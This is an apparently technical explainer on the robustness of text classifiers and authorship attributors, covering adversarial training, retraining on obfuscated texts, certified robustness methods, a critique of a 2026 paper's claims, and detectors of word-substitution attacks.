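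The classifier learns to withstand only the edits in S(x). Suppose we train the two-author attributor on extra copies of its texts with "while" and "whilst" exchanged. The choice between the two words then stops being evidence, and their weights converge. But "upon" keeps its large weight, so a writer can still avoid attribution by changing it to "on". The attributor may rely on "upon" more than before, since it can no longer use the choice between "while" and "whilst".

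The inner search also takes a lot of computation. TextFooler averaged 1,134 queries for each IMDb review, so attacking 25,000 training reviews once would take about 28 million classifications. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* describes a method that needs less computation because it shifts the embeddings instead of replacing words. The program moves each embedding to a random point nearby, takes one gradient step that raises the loss, and trains on the original and shifted versions together. The shifted embeddings needn't correspond to any real word.

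That paper trained models that rank search results or score chatbot answers, which aren't quite classifiers. It found that protection against one attack often didn't carry over to others. For example, training on word swaps or shifted embeddings gave little protection against inserted sentences. Combining several kinds of training worked better. The paper also warns that a model can look more robust than it is if the attack gets too few attempts. Its own word-level attacks tested up to 256 candidates at each of 512 steps.

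Adversarial training can make a classifier much harder to attack. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compares several defences on IMDb reviews. After ordinary training, a convolutional network kept only 0.6% of its correct labels under PWWS, a synonym attack from 2019. An adversarial training method called ASCC, which covers the whole region between a word's embedding and those of its synonyms, raised this to 74.0%. It also lowered accuracy on unedited reviews from 89.7% to 84.8%.

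### Retraining attributors on disguised texts

Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's*, tested this defence on a random forest attributor with Writeprints features. For each of 15 bloggers, they used 80 posts for training and 20 for testing. They disguised the posts with Mutant-X and with DS-PAN, a rule-based program from 2017 that swaps words, expands or contracts forms such as "don't", and deletes linking phrases and remarks in brackets.

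The table gives the percentage of test posts that the attributor got right. Each row is a training set, and each column is a version of the test posts. Guessing would give 6.7%.

| Training posts | Unedited | DS-PAN | Mutant-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 76.7 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| DS-PAN | 57.3 | 68.6 | 57.3 |
| Mutant-X | 72.0 | 48.5 | 75.7 |
| Both programs | 68.3 | 63.9 | 69.0 |
| Both programs and unedited | 66.3 | 61.2 | 68.8 |

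Mutant-X lowered the original attributor's accuracy by 32.4 points, and retraining on its output recovered 31.4 of them. The disguised posts therefore still contained plenty of evidence about their authors that the original attributor did not use. Some of this evidence may have come from Mutant-X's edits, since they depend on who the true author is.

DS-PAN was harder to undo, and retraining recovered 17.9 of the 26 points lost. It also changed the posts more, with a mean METEOR similarity of 0.38 compared with 0.46 for Mutant-X. The benefit of retraining varied between bloggers. Accuracy on DS-PAN posts rose from 45% to 80% for one blogger but never exceeded 35% for another.

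These recoveries depend on the investigator knowing which program the writer used. After a wrong guess, accuracy on Mutant-X posts was 57.3%, better than the 44.3% without retraining. On DS-PAN posts it was 48.5%, slightly worse than the 50.7% without retraining. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on disguised texts always tends to help, but the DS-PAN result doesn't support this. The drop is only about seven posts out of 300, so retraining after a wrong guess probably had little effect on DS-PAN accuracy.

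An investigator who doesn't know which program disguised the posts can train on the output of both. This gave 63.9% accuracy on DS-PAN posts and 69.0% on Mutant-X posts, but accuracy on unedited posts fell from 76.7% to 68.3%. Adding unedited posts to the mixture didn't reduce this loss. However, the researchers kept every training set at 1,200 posts, so the mixture contained fewer unedited posts than the original training set. An investigator who kept all the originals and added disguised copies might lose less accuracy.

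Zhai and colleagues tested the retrained attributor only on disguises made before the retraining. A stronger test would let Mutant-X search again with the retrained attributor guiding its edits, as a writer with query access could do. They cite Gröndahl and Asokan's work as evidence that other obfuscation programs are just as vulnerable to retraining. But the two programs Zhai and colleagues tested both make local edits, so their results don't show whether retraining would work on an essay that a language model has completely reworded.

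### Training on forgeries

Training a verifier to resist imitation means labelling forgeries as somebody else's writing, whereas disguised texts keep their author's label. In *Enhancing Adversarial Authorship Verification with Data Augmentation* (2023), Corbara and Moreo generated forgeries with small language models and added them to a verifier's training set as negative examples. Some generators learned to predict the next word in an author's texts, while others were trained against a verifier to produce texts it would accept.

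Corbara and Moreo tested the method on old novels, tweets by 17 people and the bots that imitated them, and essays by Mechanical Turk workers, some of which were written to hide the author's style. Accuracy and F1 both improved significantly in 10 of 24 comparisons and both worsened significantly in three. They call these results preliminary.

The accuracy figures overstate the improvement. On the tweets, one set of forgeries raised a support vector machine's accuracy from 87.0% to 95.6%, but its F1 score only from 0.320 to 0.323. Few of the test tweets are by any one author, so a verifier can become more accurate simply by rejecting more tweets. The largest relative gain in F1 was 77%, for a neural network on the essays, but its score rose only from 0.127 to 0.226.

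### Certifying a linear attributor

Certified robustness is a proof that no edit within a stated set changes the classifier's prediction on a given text. Adversarial training provides no such proof for edits that its search didn't find.

For a linear attributor, the proof is arithmetic. The 200-word text in the two-author example scored +2.7, which pointed to author A. Changing "while" to "whilst" lowers the score by 2.0, and each change from "upon" to "on" lowers it by 1.6. If these are the only allowed edits, the worst single edit leaves a score of +0.7, so we can certify that one edit won't change the answer. The worst pair of edits lowers the score by 3.6, to −0.9, so we can't certify the text against two edits.

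More generally, let the possible drops be d₁, d₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The label is safe against k edits if

score > d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k.

The certificate covers only the edits on its list. Suppose the list leaves out "although", which has a weight of −2.5. Replacing "while" with "although" would lower the score by 3.4 and change the answer, even though the certificate still holds for any single edit on the list.

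Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that a classifier labels correctly and for which it has a certificate. An attack limited to the edits the certificates cover can't push the classifier's accuracy on those texts below this share, because it can't change a certified label.

### Interval bounds for neural networks

A proof for a neural network has to cover every combination of swaps. A 200-word text with eight synonyms for each word has 9²⁰⁰ versions. Interval bound propagation, which Jia and colleagues applied to word substitutions in 2019, covers them all in one calculation.

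1. At each position in the text, the program looks up the embeddings of the word and its listed synonyms. It records the lowest and highest value of each number in them.
2. It calculates the lowest and highest possible output of each unit in the next layer. For a weighted sum, the lowest output combines the low end of every input with a positive weight and the high end of every input with a negative weight.
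3. It repeats this for each layer until it has a range for each label's score.
4. If the right label's lowest score is above every other label's highest score, no combination of the listed synonyms can change the answer.

The ranges are often wider than necessary. Suppose the embedding of "while" is (0.9, 0.6) and that of "whilst" is (0.5, 0.2), and a unit calculates twice the first number minus the second. The real outputs are 1.2 and 0.8. But the program tracks only a range for each number, 0.5 to 0.9 for the first and 0.2 to 0.6 for the second, so its range for the output is 0.4 to 1.6. If the right label requires an output above 0.5, both words are safe, but the program can't certify this because its range includes 0.4, which comes from combining 0.5 with 0.6, a pair that matches neither word.

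These errors can grow from layer to layer. To limit them, Jia and colleagues trained networks to minimise the worst loss that the ranges allow. This training can greatly reduce accuracy on unedited text. In the comparison by Bouri and colleagues, it lowered a recurrent network's accuracy on unedited IMDb reviews from 89.1% to 77.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, a collection of questions in ten subject categories, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 54.3%.

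### Voting on randomly altered copies

A defender can also make many randomly altered copies of a text, classify each one and take the most common label. The proof of this defence's guarantee doesn't depend on how the network works inside.

RanMASK, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2021, hides randomly chosen words. Suppose a text has L words and each copy leaves k of them visible. If an attacker replaces d words, the chance that a copy hides all the replacements is C(L − d, k)/C(L, k). Such a copy is identical to one made from the original text. The right label's share of the vote can therefore fall by at most

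Δ = 1 − C(L − d, k)/C(L, k).

With two labels, the answer can't change if the right label's share was originally above 1/2 + Δ.

For a 20-word review in which the attacker replaces two words, Δ is 0.195 if each copy shows two words, so a vote share above 69.5% is enough for a certificate. If each copy shows ten words, Δ rises to 0.763, and even a unanimous vote is not enough. A useful guarantee therefore requires hiding most of the text, including most of the evidence the classifier could use.

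SAFER, which Ye, Gong and Liu published in 2020, replaces words with random synonyms instead of hiding them. If "while" and "whilst" each have ten equally likely replacements and share eight of them, swapping one for the other changes the vote by at most 20 percentage points, because the random replacement comes from the shared words 80% of the time. This guarantee depends on the synonym lists. The masking guarantee allows any replacement word, but it doesn't cover insertions or deletions.

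In practice, the defender estimates the vote from a limited number of copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated probability. With 1,000 copies, the classifier also has to run 1,000 times for every text.

Masking would particularly harm an attributor, because its evidence is spread over many small writing habits. It would also offer little protection against paraphrasing by a language model, which may change nearly every word. As d approaches L, Δ approaches 1 and no certificate is possible.

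### A claimed improvement from 2026

Bouri and colleagues limit how much a network's output can change when its input changes. Let M_j be an upper limit on the slope of the output F with respect to input number j, and T_jk a limit on how fast that slope changes as input k varies. For a change δ in the input, they prove that

|F(x + δ) − F(x)| ≤ Σ M_j|δ_j| + ½ Σ T_jk|δ_j||δ_k|.

Their training method adds these limits to the loss, which encourages the network to have gentle slopes and little curvature. They claim that limiting curvature as well as slopes gives tighter guarantees than an earlier method that limited only slopes.

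The inequality is correct, but its curvature term can't tighten the guarantee. M_j limits the slope everywhere between the two inputs, so the first sum is already a valid bound, and the second sum is never negative. With one input variable, M = 2, T = 1 and δ = 0.5, the slope alone limits the change to 1, while the full formula allows 1.125. Penalising curvature may still improve training, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments rather than this proof.

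The paper also reports a "certified robust accuracy" of 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers. This figure is the share of correctly labelled texts that kept their label under PSO, an attack that searches for combinations of word swaps. It is not the share of texts proven robust, and the experiments give no certified accuracies.

The next table shows the convolutional network's results as percentages. The "kept" columns give the share of correct labels that stayed correct after an attack. The "overall" columns give that share multiplied by the accuracy on unedited texts, which estimates the share of all texts that the network labels correctly both before and after the attack.

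| Training | IMDb, unedited | IMDb, kept under PWWS | IMDb, overall | Yahoo, unedited | Yahoo, kept under PSO | Yahoo, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 72.6 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 75.9 | 62.0 | 63.1 | 54.8 | 34.6 |
| Slope limits | 90.2 | 76.3 | 68.8 | 72.8 | 67.3 | 49.0 |
| Slope and curvature limits | 79.4 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 63.3 | 90.7 | 57.4 |

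On IMDb, adding the curvature limits makes the overall result worse, because the network mislabels more unedited reviews. On Yahoo! Answers, adding them still helps, but the lead over slope limits alone shrinks from 23.4 points to 8.4.

Even that lead is uncertain. Accuracy under attack was higher than accuracy on unedited texts in 10 of the 12 tests with curvature limits, but never with any other method. The figures for the other methods may be shares of all texts, as accuracy under attack usually is, rather than of the correctly labelled ones. In that case, slope limits alone would do better on Yahoo! Answers too, by 67.3% to 57.4%.

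The list of allowed swaps is another weakness. Bouri and colleagues allow each word to be swapped for up to eight near neighbours in GloVe, an ordinary word embedding that can place opposites close together. A certificate may therefore require the same label for two texts with different meanings. The list can also leave out synonyms, and the method doesn't cover deleted words.

A guarantee against paraphrase would harm authorship attribution more than sentiment analysis. An attribution model can sometimes use "whilst" as evidence and still be certified on a particular text, if the other evidence is strong enough. But if its answer had to stay the same whenever "while" and "whilst" were swapped, in any text, the model could not use that choice as evidence. Requiring the same for every edit that preserves meaning would rule out most of what stylometry measures.

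### Detecting edited texts

A detector leaves the classifier unchanged and flags suspicious texts. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses ELECTRA, a language model trained to recognise words that another model has replaced.

1. ELECTRA estimates how likely it is that each token is a replacement.
2. The program masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It runs the classifier on the text with and without the masks, and squares the change in confidence for the label that the unmasked text received.
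4. If the result is above a threshold, normally 0.09, it flags the text. This corresponds to a change in confidence of 0.3.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news story about an email scam. The classifier's answer changed from science and technology to world news, with a confidence of 0.54. After the masking, it gave science and technology a confidence of 0.96, so its confidence in world news was at most 0.04. The square of that drop in world news confidence is at least 0.25, well above the threshold.

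Zhu and colleagues tested the detector on attacks against BERT classifiers for news, film reviews and Yelp reviews. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of unedited texts, it detected between 96.3% and 100% of the edited ones. It did about as well against Morris and colleagues' stricter version of TextFooler, whose edits human readers had found hard to notice. Processing 2,444 news texts took 35.3 seconds, compared with 8.9 seconds for classification alone. A detector that deletes each word in turn took 384.1 seconds.

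Most warnings would be false if edited texts were rare, as with detectors of human disguise. If attackers had edited one text in 100, about 91% of warnings would be false.

None of the attackers in these tests tried to avoid the detector. ELECTRA is publicly available, so an attacker who knew about the detector could run it on each candidate word and reject any that it flags. An attacker could also spread the edits over more than five words, so that masking five of them wouldn't restore the original label. These extra limits might make attacks less successful, but the experiments don't show by how much.

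Tuck and Verma (2026), in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, look for instability inside the classifier. Their program uses gradients to rank the words by importance, then masks the top 20 one at a time and measures how far the text's embedding moves. On average, the embedding moved twice as far for attacked texts as for unedited ones. A small recurrent network learns to detect attacked texts from these measurements.

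The method's accuracy ranged from 75.5% to 96.8% over 18 combinations of texts, classifiers and attacks. All five results below 85% were for BERT-Attack, which replaces words with others that fit the context. The method also needs access to the classifier's parameters and a training set of attacked texts.

The detector can fail on an unfamiliar attack. After training on DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, it had an F1 score of 0.943 against that attack but only 0.649 against BERT-Attack. That is lower than the 0.667 it would get by flagging every text, if half the test texts were attacked. When trained on BERT-Attack, it scored 0.862 against misspellings. Tuck and Verma didn't test attackers who knew about the detector either.

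No one has tried either detector on an attributor. Zhu and colleagues note that the words ELECTRA finds least natural in unedited texts are often names and rare words. Masking them usually has little effect on a classifier that sorts news by subject. But an odd word may be an author's most recognisable habit, so masking it could change an attributor's answer even on unedited text. Searching for words that look out of place could also miss a complete rewrite by a language model, which may contain none.

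### Detecting obfuscation and the effect on privacy

According to Zhai and colleagues, the 2020 study by Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan showed that a detector can recognise the output of existing obfuscation programs with high accuracy. These programs predate the detector, so they couldn't have been designed to avoid it, and the result doesn't show how well the detector would work against a writer who knew about it.

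Such a detector could help an investigator choose between an ordinary attributor and a retrained one, even if it couldn't identify the writer. In Zhai's experiment, training on both obfuscation programs lowered accuracy by 8.4 points on unedited posts and raised it by about 19 on disguised ones. An investigator using a single attributor for every post would do better with the retrained one only if more than about 31% of the posts were disguised. With a reliable detector, the investigator could use the retrained attributor only on posts flagged as disguised, and benefit even if disguise was rare.

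Zhai and colleagues also propose a detector that would identify which program a writer had used, but they didn't build one. Their best results assume the program is known, so those results may be hard to achieve in practice.

They call the investigator the attacker and the writer the defender, the reverse of the usual terms. They acknowledge that identifying who wrote a disguised text harms privacy, and say they want to encourage better obfuscation. But an improved program can't protect texts already published, and an investigator can retrain an attributor on the output of the older programs that disguised them.

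Training a verifier on forgeries can protect people instead. If the verifier learns to reject imitations, framing a colleague by copying their style becomes harder. The verifier may also reject more of a person's own disguised writing, which would help that person stay anonymous.
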